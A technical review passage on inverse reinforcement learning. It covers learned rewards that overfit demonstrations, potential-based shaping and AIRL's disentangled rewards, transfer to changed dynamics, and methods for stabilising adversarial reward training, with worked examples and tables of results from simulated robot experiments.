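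Suppose three experts take different routes to the same place. The learned reward gives their routes totals of 5, 4 and 1, and the model's expected total is 4. The penalties, which are the squared differences from 4, are 1, 0 and 9. To reduce them, training has to bring the first and third totals closer to the expected total, even if the third expert supplied only one demonstration.

Ovinnikov and colleagues tried this on a grid with three routes between opposite corners and very different numbers of demonstrations for each. The paper gives these numbers as 400, 25 and 3 in one place and 40, 10 and 1 in another. The reward network overfitted to the demonstrated paths both without a penalty and with a penalty on large weights. With the invariance penalty, the learned reward accounted for all three routes. The evidence consists of pictures of the learned rewards.

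They also tested frozen rewards on simulated walking and running robots. They learned each reward from ten trajectories, then used it to train a new policy for a million steps on a robot whose body parts had randomly altered masses. The table shows the true reward, averaged over five seeds, earned by policies trained on rewards that AIRL had learned. The smoothness penalty limits how fast the classifier's output can change with its input.

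| | Ant | Walker | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 581 | −3 | 78 | 2,046 | 4,452 |
| Smoothness penalty | 1,194 | 3,388 | 3,383 | 4,389 | 1,789 |
| Invariance penalty | 1,880 | 4,163 | 3,335 | 4,478 | 5,108 |
| Expert | 3,168 | 3,565 | 3,120 | 4,341 | 4,774 |

On Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah, the ordinary smoothness penalty accounts for most or all of the improvement. The invariance penalty has a clearer advantage on Humanoid, where smoothing made the reward much worse.

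The "experts" in this test differed mainly through random noise added to trained policies, which is a weak substitute for people with different habits. The researchers also chose the penalty's strength separately for each robot, and the best strength varied. Someone with only demonstrations has no true reward with which to choose it. The performance of the policy trained alongside the reward would be a poor guide, because the penalty did not significantly change it.

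### What the usual remedies repair

More demonstrations help if they cover new situations. On the Fetch task, Szot and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations but kept the goals inside the original cube. With the largest test cube, AIRL's reward led to 42% success with five demonstrations and 38% with 100. BC-IRL's rates were 69% and 76%, but its runs varied enough that this difference could be noise.

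Theory also gives a rate at which additional data should help. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the expert's policy with a ReLU network. Out of all the rewards that would produce that policy, they then choose the one with the smallest average square. After N recorded steps, the squared error of this reward is at most proportional to

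N^(−2β/(d + 2β))

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of state variables, and β measures how smooth the expert's Q-values are. They also prove a lower bound with the same rate, so in the worst case no method can learn such rewards much faster.

With β = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data when the state has two variables, and about 180 times as much when it has 26, as in the peg task from guided cost learning. Real tasks may need less data than this worst case, since a robot's states often vary in only a few ways.

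The bound also averages the error over the states that the expert visits, so it gives no guarantee for a policy that starts in a state the expert never visits, however large N is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves finite-sample guarantees that don't depend on a particular network architecture, with separate terms for errors in the estimated policy and in the Q-values.

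The learner can also cover more states by practising in new settings while the reward is still training. *TW-CRL* (2025) tested this in a maze where the demonstrations had goals in a single cell, but the goal could be elsewhere during training and testing. When it could be in any cell, GAIL's return fell from 159 to 55, while the return of the paper's method fell only from 253 to 221. The reward was not frozen, so this is weaker evidence of transfer than the Fetch results.

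Weight and smoothness penalties remove sharp peaks, but they don't distinguish relevant inputs from irrelevant ones. Żołna and colleagues tried spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input, and the learner still failed with the extra blocks. They explain that the classifier must be able to detect the red block's position to give a useful reward, so it can also detect the positions of the other blocks. A general penalty isn't designed to suppress only the second ability.

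Making the network smaller doesn't reliably prevent memorisation either. The network that learned the X had a single hidden layer of 128 units, or about 500 weights. Large networks may even be easier to train. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* that their algorithm finds the globally optimal reward for certain networks with far more weights than they need. This result addresses the local optima that neural rewards introduced, but finding the global optimum won't prevent memorisation if the objective favours a memorised path.

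Fixed features look more promising. Żołna and colleagues also trained a tiny classifier on top of a convolutional network with fixed random weights. When attempts were also cut short, this beat behaviour cloning on the task with the extra blocks, but did clearly worse than TRAIL. Random features make the blocks' positions harder to memorise. Features pretrained on real images could have the opposite effect, because they represent every object more clearly, including the irrelevant ones. Pretrained features alone weren't enough for the off-road cost maps either.

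Telling the network which parts of the state matter addresses the problem more directly. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model identifies these parts from an instruction. Training then penalises the reward for changing when only the other parts change. In tests with simulated and real robot arms, it outperformed earlier IRL methods that use language, with up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. But the language model can misinterpret an ambiguous instruction and mark something the person cares about as irrelevant, which would train the reward to ignore it.

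## Rewards that absorb the environment's dynamics

A reward network that ignores every irrelevant detail can still fail when the environment changes, such as when a wall moves or a robot loses the use of a leg. Demonstrations show which actions the expert prefers, but not whether the expert prefers an action for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to, which depend on the environment's dynamics. A network that mixes the two builds part of the training environment into its reward. This does not show up in the training loss, because the mixed reward explains the demonstrations perfectly.

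### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to change a reward without changing the best behaviour. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and replace the reward with

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the extra terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

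[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. This requires bounded potentials and γ below 1, or episodes that end at a potential of zero. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. Every policy's expected total therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

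The same is true of the maximum-entropy expert, who sometimes makes mistakes. Kang (2026) gives a short proof in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). It therefore multiplies every exp(Q) in that state by the same factor, which leaves the action probabilities unchanged. The expert behaves the same way under the original and shaped rewards, so more demonstrations in the same environment can't distinguish the two. The value of Φ is free in every state, which leaves 1,024 free numbers for a 32×32 grid.

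Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, shaping of this form is the only change guaranteed to be safe when the transitions are unknown. In a particular environment, other changes may also be safe, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) derives the full set for each task. A learned reward can contain any of these changes, including ones that are harmful in another environment.

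### Swapping two destinations

Suppose an agent at a start state can go left to A, where the reward is 1, or right to B, where the reward is 0. The episode then ends, and there is no discounting. The values of A and B are 1 and 0, and the value of the start state is 1 because the best choice leads to A.

Shaping the reward with these values as the potential gives a reward of 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 for going left and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for going right. The rewards at A and B both become zero. If the network takes only the state and action as input, it learns a reward of 0 for left and −1 for right.

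Then someone swaps the destinations.

| | Left, before | Right, before | Left, after | Right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | A | B | B | A |
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped reward of state and action | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Shaped reward of state, action and next state | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The reward over state and action still favours left, which now leads to B. When the same shaping also depends on the next state, the −1 applies to arriving at B, so the agent correctly goes right. In the version Fu and colleagues use, the agent returns to the start and chooses again, so an agent following the state-action reward repeats the wrong choice forever and its losses grow without limit.

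The shaped reward in this example equals, up to a constant, the advantage that the network f in AIRL's single-transition classifier learns from states and actions. An agent can maximise it by taking the highest-scoring action at every step, without considering where that action leads, so as a reward for a new environment it is no better than a copied policy.

Adding the next state to the network's input doesn't solve the problem by itself. During training, "goes right" and "arrives at B" always happen together, so the network can assign the −1 to either.

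### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to give f a fixed structure:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward to keep, and h is a learned potential that accounts for the shaping. Training fits both as parts of the same classifier. Afterwards, a new policy trains on g alone. Because g depends only on the state, it cannot assign a reward to the action "left".

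The function f must still depend on the next state. Gleave and Toyer point out that f has to equal the advantage, which differs between actions in the same state, so a function of the state alone cannot fit it.

In the example, one solution sets g to 0, 1 and 0 and h to 1, 1 and 0 for the start, A and B. Going left then gives f = 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 and going right gives −1, as required. After the swap, g still gives A a reward of 1, whichever action leads there.

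Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the value function plus a constant. If outcomes are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting this equal to f and rearranging gives

[g(s) − h(s)] − [r(s) − V(s)] = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)]

The left side doesn't depend on s′, so V − h must be the same for every state the agent can reach from s in one step. If the sets of reachable states overlap enough to connect the whole environment, V − h is the same everywhere, and then g − r is constant too.

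Kang stresses that the result needs every one of its conditions:

- **Decomposability.** Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of links must connect all states. The example fails this condition because no action leads to the start. Adding 5 to both g and h there leaves f unchanged, so training can't rule it out. This does no harm while every episode visits the start exactly once, but in a new environment with a way back, the agent might keep returning to collect the extra 5.
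- **Deterministic outcomes.** If going left leads to A or B by chance, f should still be a single number, the log-probability of going left. But h(s′) makes f vary with the outcome, so the classifier can't fit the advantage exactly.
- **A true reward that depends only on the state.** If the expert also dislikes using large motor torques, g has no way to represent that.
- **Complete training.** The policy has to match the expert, and the classifier has to reach its optimum. Before then, f partly reflects the current policy's mistakes.

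In practice, AIRL can recover the true reward even when actions have random outcomes. Fu and colleagues tested it on environments with 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn transition matrices. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on g was optimal under new transitions. When g depended on both state and action, the new policy was only slightly better than random.

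Fu and colleagues also claim, too strongly, that a reward can be safe under all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. The reward in the last row of the table depends on the next state and, by the shaping theorem, is safe under any dynamics. Their proof does rule out a reward that depends on the action, which is the case that matters for f.

### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested transfer in two simulated tasks. In the first, a point had to get around a wall to reach a goal. The way around was on the left during training and on the right during the test. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and then the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. For each test, they froze the learned reward and trained a new policy.

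When g depended only on the state, the point consistently reached the goal. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a movement that did not appear in the demonstrations. When g depended on both state and action, the point tried to follow its old path, which the wall now blocked, and the ant failed to move forwards.

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) repeated both tests and added their own method in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The table shows their average returns over five runs.

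| Reward used to train the new policy | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state only | −8.07 | 175.5 |
| AIRL, state and action | −19.28 | 46.1 |
| Qureshi and colleagues' method | −7.01 | 348.4 |
| True reward | −4.98 | 432.7 |

In the maze, limiting g to states closed more than three-quarters of the gap in return between the state-action reward and the true reward, but on the ant it closed only a third. In Fu and colleagues' own ant experiment, the state-only reward led to a return of 130.3, compared with 315.5 for the true reward. In both papers, the state-only reward's return on the ant was 41% of the true reward's. GAIL's policy, transferred directly to the disabled ant, scored −58.8.

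These tests are weaker evidence for neural rewards than they seem, because in Fu and colleagues' continuous tasks g was linear and only h was a neural network. The reward that transferred therefore had very little capacity, which may have helped as much as leaving out the action input. A neural g that takes only states as input could still memorise the demonstrated paths, since those paths consist of states.

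### What a state-only reward leaves out

Qureshi and colleagues attribute the ant's poor return to the true reward's penalty on large torques. The agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps. Restricting the reward to states can also lower scores when nothing changes between training and testing. On HalfCheetah, Fu and colleagues' policy scored 892 with a state-only g and 1,840 with a state-action g. In Qureshi and colleagues' experiments, the corresponding scores were 121 and 1,826.

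Their own method lets the reward depend on actions but replaces the free potential h with empowerment, a measure of how much the agent can influence what happens next. It also encourages the policy to seek states with high empowerment. The method reached 81% of the true reward's return on the disabled ant.

The theory doesn't explain this success. Fixing the potential selects one of the many rewards that fit, but that reward is correct only if the potential matches the value function up to a constant, and there is no general reason why empowerment should. Action inputs alone don't explain the success either, because AIRL with those inputs did worst. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the extra incentive to seek empowerment may have given the reward network more varied behaviour to learn from, but two tasks are not enough to establish that.

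### Disputes over the algorithm and the conditions

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the choice of policy algorithm accounts for much of AIRL's poor reputation for transfer. SAC gives the agent an entropy bonus. The paper proves that a reward learned with SAC can contain an extra term that depends on the expert's action probabilities, and therefore on the training environment. It recommends learning the reward with PPO, which in its basic form has no such bonus, and then using SAC to train the new policy.

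The tests covered three maze transfers and two ants, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. Over five seeds, the combination came close to SAC trained on the true reward in all five tests. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. This suggests that some earlier failures came from the algorithms used to learn the reward or retrain the policy rather than from the structure of f.

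The proof assumes an expert who maximises only reward, while AIRL's derivation assumes one who also values entropy. The proof therefore shows what goes wrong when the expert and the learner have different objectives, but not that SAC is unsuitable in general. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends the same combination of PPO and SAC, but for a different reason, the algorithms' training variance.

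Zhang and colleagues also want to replace decomposability, which they show can be too weak. Their example has a middle state that leads to itself or to either of two dead ends, each with probability ⅓. All three states are linked, but they show that the potential doesn't have to be constant. They propose the condition

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where P is the matrix of transition probabilities averaged over the expert's actions, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states.

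This condition is also too weak. Suppose every action sends the expert to a uniformly random state. The condition and decomposability both hold, but the expert's choices don't affect where it goes, so we can't infer from them which states it prefers. Averaging over actions discards the differences between them, which are the only evidence about the reward.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition based on the differences between actions' transition matrices. The paper subtracts every other action's matrix from that of one action and stacks the results. A single expert determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if this stack has rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. If every action has the same effect, the rank is zero. If outcomes are deterministic, the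 condition is equivalent to decomposability.

### Experts in more than one environment

Watching the expert in a second environment can also resolve the ambiguity. In the example with two destinations, let x be how much the expert prefers going left to going right, regardless of destination, and let y be how much it prefers A to B. Under the maximum-entropy model, the log odds of going left are x + y before the swap and x − y after it.

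Suppose the expert goes left 73% of the time before the swap, so the log odds are 1. This fits both x = 0, y = 1 and x = 1, y = 0. If the expert goes left only 27% of the time after the swap, the log odds are −1, so x = 0 and y = 1, which means the expert wants to reach A. If it still goes left 73% of the time, then x = 1 and y = 0, which means it likes going left regardless of where that leads.

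Rolland and colleagues work out when this succeeds in general. For each environment i, the reward must satisfy

r(s, a) = log π_i(a | s) + v_i(s) − γ_i Σ_s′ T_i(s′ | s, a) v_i(s′)

where π_i is the expert's policy and v_i is its unknown value function. Since the reward is the same in both environments, the two right-hand sides must be equal. This gives one equation for each state and action, and 2|S| unknown values. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. It may depend on actions, and outcomes may be random.

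The two experts can even be in the same environment if they discount the future differently. An impatient expert and a patient one respond differently to a reward that takes longer to reach.

Observing more experts cannot fully determine the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves entirely on its own. Adding 10 to the reward whenever it rains changes nobody's decisions if nobody can affect the rain. This ambiguity is harmless as long as that holds, but an agent that could move somewhere drier would need to know how much the expert dislikes rain.

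The reward doesn't always need to be fully identified. Rolland and colleagues also give a weaker condition under which any reward that fits two experts leads to optimal behaviour in a particular third environment. Their results assume a finite set of states and exact knowledge of the experts' policies. When the transition matrices are estimated from data, even the rank is hard to check, because tiny errors can change it.

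Economists often use prior knowledge instead. Kang describes a method that fixes the reward of one action in every state, such as the cost of replacing a bus engine. The shaping ambiguity leaves one unknown potential per state, and each fixed reward gives one equation, so the other rewards can be solved for. If the assumed reward is wrong, the recovered reward contains a shaping term and may not transfer to different dynamics.

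### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

If each demonstration is expensive but changing the environment is cheap, it makes sense to choose the environments carefully. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm for this. It first asks for demonstrations in each available environment in turn, to get a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it chooses the environment P with the largest information gain:

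gain(P) = ‖H^(−1/2) H_P H^(−1/2)‖

The matrix H_P measures how strongly the expert's behaviour in P would respond to small changes in the reward. H is the sum of these matrices over all the demonstrations so far. Suppose there are two independent aspects of the reward, and the information so far is 10 about the first and 0.1 about the second. An environment that adds 5 to the first has a gain of 0.5, while one that adds 1 to the second has a gain of 10. The algorithm chooses the second environment although it provides less information in total. (The experiments used a related formula that performed better.)

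Villin and colleagues prove that the worst loss across the available environments then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. Environments outside the set may have an additional error that more demonstrations can't remove, because none of the available environments reveals the relevant part of the reward.

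In one test, the algorithm could choose from 100 random mazes. Without the initial round, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary cells. A person in an unsolvable maze might give up or search systematically, so this result may not carry over to human experts.

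The next table shows the worst loss of true value (×100) over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. The training environments in the "evenly varied" sets all differed from one another to a similar degree, while in the "unevenly varied" sets some were nearly redundant and others were unlike the rest.

| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no initial round | 2.86 | 12.63 |
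| Active choice with initial round | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the evenly varied sets, most of the improvement came simply from using more than one environment. Choosing the environments carefully mattered more when they varied unevenly. The guarantee doesn't cover the best version, because that version skipped the initial round that the proof requires.

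In the last two rows, the reward that IRL learned in a single environment led to larger losses on unseen dynamics than a directly copied policy did. This counts against single-environment IRL, because transfer is one of the main reasons to learn a reward.

All of these experiments used small environments and linear rewards with a separate feature for each state and action. Villin and colleagues suggest extending the method to neural rewards by treating the last hidden layer as the features, but they haven't tested this extension.

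### Shaping as a learning aid

Engineers also add shaping on purpose, using intermediate rewards to guide an agent toward a distant goal. An agent rewarded only at the goal may take a very long time to find it. Ng and colleagues describe how to build potentials from the distance to the goal or from a series of subgoals.

If an engineer gives an agent a reward of 1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step away, the agent can collect more reward by stepping back and forth than by reaching the goal. If the shaping reward is instead the change in a potential, and there is no discounting, each step back subtracts exactly what the step forward added. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that aren't based on a potential.

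Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner with the potential added to its initial Q-values. This shaping therefore acts as a better initial estimate of the Q-values, which further learning can correct.

The most helpful potential is the value function, because the best action then has the highest immediate reward in every state. The shaped reward is then the advantage again, so it is the easiest to learn from in the training environment but can fail when actions lead to different states. An engineer who adds shaping knows the potential and can subtract the shaping later, but nobody knows which part of a learned reward over states and actions is shaping.

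AIRL provides both parts, so a researcher could also keep h as a learning aid in the new environment. The best policy would stay the same, because the shaping term evaluates h at the next state the agent actually reaches. But h approximates the old environment's value function, so in the maze with the moved wall it would tend to draw the agent towards the old route, which could slow learning. EvIL, covered in the next section, learns a potential specifically to speed up retraining.

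## Unstable training and rewards that cannot teach a new policy

A learned reward can fail even when the environment stays the same. In a retraining test, researchers freeze the reward, discard the policy trained alongside it, and train a new policy from scratch. When the cost function that guided cost learning produced for a pouring task was tested this way, only 34% of the almonds landed in the cup.

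Early IRL methods came close to running this test in every round, because they found the best policy for each candidate reward. GAIL, AIRL and their relatives reduce the training needed by alternating small updates to the reward and the policy. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy et al., 2024) points out that these small updates do not guarantee that the final reward can train a policy from scratch.

### Why joint training goes in circles

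Suppose an agent chooses a position x, starting from 0, and the expert always chooses 1. The reward is wx, a straight line whose slope w also starts at 0. Each round updates the slope and then the position:

w ← w + 0.5(1 − x)

x ← x + 0.5w

| Round | Policy's position x | Reward's slope w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 2.02 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.91 | −1.02 |
| 12 | −0.03 | −0.22 |

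The slope builds up while the policy is to the left of the expert, so the policy overshoots, reaching 2 before the slope turns negative. The policy then overshoots in the other direction, and neither it nor the slope ever settles.

A researcher who stopped in round 9 would have a policy within 0.09 of the expert. But the final reward slopes downwards, because it was last updated to pull the policy back from 2. A new policy trained on it from 0 would move left, away from the expert, and never stop.

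Unlike a straight line, a network can represent a reward that peaks at 1, but it can also lose what it learned earlier in training. Suppose early policies often took a wrong turn that the expert never takes. Training lowers the reward there until the policy avoids it. After that, neither the expert nor the policy visits the place, and its reward can drift upwards as updates for other states change the shared weights. This may not affect the current policy, which already avoids the place. A new policy starts out acting more or less at random, so it takes the wrong turn almost immediately, and the reward may no longer discourage it.

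### Rewards that failed in their own environment

*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) tested IRL on a problem that should have been easy. A simulated robot arm had to complete a task while moving its gripper at a certain speed. The learner was given the task reward and had to infer only the speed reward, using AIRL's classifier and 60,000 expert trajectories.

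The agent trained during IRL moved at the right speed, but a new agent trained on the frozen reward did not, even with the same task and target. The learned speed reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one. Every agent completed the task, so the failure would not have shown up in success rates alone.

The low correlation would be weak evidence on its own, since potential-based shaping can lower it without changing the best policy. The new agent's behaviour is more convincing. With 60,000 trajectories, a shortage of demonstrations is unlikely to be the cause.

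Glazer and colleagues then trained a single speed reward against several experts at once. With five targets in one task, new agents reached 82% to 93% of the desired speed on new targets, but only 20% to 50% on other tasks. With six tasks and five targets in each, the reward also worked on a task not used in training. The new agent's speed there was 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 for an agent trained without any speed reward. The learned reward's correlation with the true reward was 0.88 on this task, though the earlier 0.18 came from a different test. Much of the improvement probably comes from training on thirty pairs of experts and policies, because a cue that happens to separate one pair is unlikely to separate them all.

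Sapora and colleagues found the same kind of failure in simulated walking robots. They had 100 expert trajectories for each robot and used a version of GAIL that already included common stabilisers. On Ant, a new policy trained on the final reward earned a negative return. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, the new policies stopped improving well below the expert's level.

They made three main changes:

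- **A buffer of old samples.** The reward network trains against trajectories from all past policies instead of only the latest. If two of ten past policies took the wrong turn half the time, it still appears in 10% of the buffer's trajectories, so training keeps its reward low.
- **An ensemble.** Five reward networks train against five separate policies, and the final reward is their average. A state that one policy never visits may be familiar to another.
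- **Resets.** Training occasionally replaces the policy with an untrained one, less often as it goes on. The reward network therefore keeps seeing the states that a beginner visits.

The next table shows the correlation between the learned and true rewards in the states that the learner visited.

| Method | One policy | Five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| With a larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
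| With the buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| With resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| All changes | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The standard errors with one policy are around 0.1, so only the larger differences in that column mean much. With five policies, resets alone did almost as well as everything together. Increasing the network from 128 to 512 units per layer made the correlation worse, so the original network's problem wasn't a lack of capacity.

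With all the changes, new policies performed much better in the original environment, but on Walker and Ant they needed a lot of training to do so.

### Evolving a shaping term

A reward can have the right optimum and still be very slow to learn from. IRL has no way to prefer a quicker one, because its loss is the same whatever potential-based shaping the reward contains. EvIL therefore adds a second stage that learns a potential for the finished reward:

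1. Make 64 copies of a potential network and add random noise to the weights of each.
2. Train a new policy with each shaped reward.
3. Score each copy by the area under its policy's learning curve, which is larger if the policy improves sooner.
4. Move the original weights towards the noise that produced high scores.

Sapora and colleagues repeated this 300 times. Unlike BC-IRL, the method never has to differentiate through the policy's training.

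The learning curves show the learned reward because the true reward is unknown. Making the potential larger doesn't by itself raise the score, because its contributions cancel over a full episode.

The evolved potential sped up retraining on all four robots. On Hopper and Humanoid, the new policies matched or beat the expert, and on Ant the return was thousands of points higher than with ordinary IRL. The potential also helped when 5% of the robot's actions were random and when its limb lengths changed.

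In theory the expert's value function is the ideal potential, but using an estimate of it slowed learning on three of the four robots. The estimate comes from training a skilled policy, so it is probably accurate only in states that a skilled policy visits, and a new policy mostly visits other states.

The shaping requires 19,200 training runs, although each covers only the early part of training. Sapora and colleagues recommend it only where there is a simulator that takes little compute to run. The shaping only helps a policy find the learned reward's optimum sooner, so if that optimum is wrong, the policy reaches the wrong behaviour faster.

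### Rewards that passed the test

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) had reported much better results four years earlier in *f-IRL*. They learned each reward from a single expert trajectory, froze the reward, and trained a new policy on it to convergence. The table gives the new policy's true return as a fraction of the expert's.

| Reward learned by | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
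| f-IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| AIRL | – | – | −0.03 | – |

The AIRL result is weak evidence about retraining because, in Ni and colleagues' reimplementation, AIRL's original policy had already failed to imitate the expert. It earned 19% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah and at most 1% on the other robots.

f-IRL tries to make the policy visit each state as often as the expert does. It has a classifier, but only to estimate the ratio of the expert's visits to the policy's. A separate reward network learns from that ratio:

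∇L = (1/αT) · cov(Σ h(ρ_E/ρ), Σ ∇r)

Here ρ_E and ρ are the two visit densities, T is the number of steps and α is the weight on entropy. The covariance is over the policy's trajectories, and the function h depends on how the method measures the difference between the densities. For one common measure, h(u) = −u.

Suppose the expert takes route A on 80% of trips and route B on the rest, while the policy takes each on 50%, with α and T both equal to 1. The expert-to-policy visit ratios are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The gradient for A's reward is −0.3, so gradient descent raises that reward, as it would using the difference in visitation counts (0.8 − 0.5). Once the policy matches the expert, both ratios are 1, the covariance is zero, and the reward network stops changing. It still gives A a higher reward than B, whereas GAIL's classifier no longer scores A above B.

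### What could explain the difference

The separate reward network can't be the whole explanation, because EvIL's reward update also vanishes when the policy matches the expert. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation either, since Sapora and colleagues had a hundred times as many demonstrations. Both groups also used rewards that depend only on states.

Two other differences look more important. Ni and colleagues describe a full round of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning between reward updates, while EvIL's baseline takes a small policy step. Ni and colleagues' policies also maximise entropy along with reward, during both IRL and retraining, while the objective Sapora and colleagues state has no entropy term. Rewards from maximum-entropy IRL worked about as well for retraining as those from f-IRL, which suggests that what the two methods share matters more than f-IRL's gradient.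 Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time.

The success may also depend on the training settings. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) reran f-IRL with the same demonstrations but standardised batch sizes and training lengths. On Ant, its policy earned a return of 980, or 17% of the expert's, compared with 63% to 82% for the versions in the original paper.

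Passing the retraining test doesn't guarantee transfer either. In Szot and colleagues' test, f-IRL failed from new starting points. On the ant with two disabled legs, f-IRL's reward produced a return of 141, compared with 316 for the true reward.

### What stabilisers do to the reward

The example of the agent on a line shows why a stable reward isn't necessarily useful. Training can penalise the steepness of the reward's slope by w²/2, or it can penalise the agent's effort by x²/2. Like entropy in the maximum-entropy model, the effort penalty stops the policy from going to extremes.

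| Added to training | Final position | Final slope | New policy on the frozen reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Circles around 1 | Circles around 0 | Usually runs off to one side |
| Penalty on the reward | 1 | 0 | Stays where it started |
| Effort cost for the agent | 1 | 1 | Reaches 1 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | Reaches 0.5 |

Adding either the penalty on the reward or the effort cost stops the circling. The penalty alone leaves a flat reward, from which a new agent can learn nothing, while the effort cost alone leaves a slope that leads a new agent to the expert's position, provided that the new agent has the same effort cost. With both, the reward is usable, but the agent stops halfway to the expert's position.

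Averaging over the rounds has a similar limitation. Over a full cycle without a stabiliser, the average position is about 1 and the average slope is about 0. A mixture of the past policies therefore imitates the expert on average, but the averaged reward is flat.

In practice, classifiers also need other forms of regularisation. A gradient penalty discourages the classifier's output from changing too steeply with its input, and spectral normalisation has a similar effect. Both give the policy a smoother reward to optimise. A variational bottleneck adds noise to a hidden layer and limits how much information about the input gets through, so the classifier can't use every small detail to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's. The reward may then miss some details that matter.

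*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experimental comparison by Orsini and colleagues, in which regularising the classifier could make a substantial difference, especially on harder tasks, though the effect depended on the algorithm's other settings. These penalties may be necessary for a good policy, but they aren't sufficient for a good reward, since the EvIL baseline that failed to retrain a single robot properly had a gradient penalty.

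### Limiting how far the reward can move

Chen and colleagues try to prevent instability by restricting each change to the reward. They maximise the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, which they write as

ℓ(θ) = J(π_E, r_θ) − J(π_θ, r_θ)

where J is a policy's expected reward plus its entropy (they leave out the expert's entropy, which is constant). The policy π_θ is the best one for the reward r_θ, so evaluating a new reward exactly means training a new policy. To avoid this, they keep the old policy while they look for a better reward:

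ℓ_old(θ) = J(π_E, r_θ) − J(π_old, r_θ)

This estimate is accurate for tiny changes and too optimistic for large ones, because the old policy doesn't take advantage of the new reward. In the earlier example with two routes, let the reward be r for A and 0 for B, with an old policy that takes each route half the time.

| Reward for A | True log-likelihood | Estimate with the old policy |
|---|---|---|
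| 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1.39 | −0.50 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −1.01 | 0.81 |

The estimate keeps rising with r, but the true likelihood peaks at 1.39. By r = 5, the reward explains the expert's behavior worse than no reward does.

Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty. If ε is the largest change in reward for any state and action, they prove that

ℓ(θ_new) ≥ ℓ_old(θ_new) − Cε

The two sides are equal at the old reward, so any new reward that increases the right-hand side must also increase the true likelihood. If each update maximises the right-hand side, the likelihood therefore never goes down. This is the monotonic guarantee of trust region reward optimisation. The guarantee assumes a finite set of actions, bounded rewards, and an exactly optimal policy in every round.

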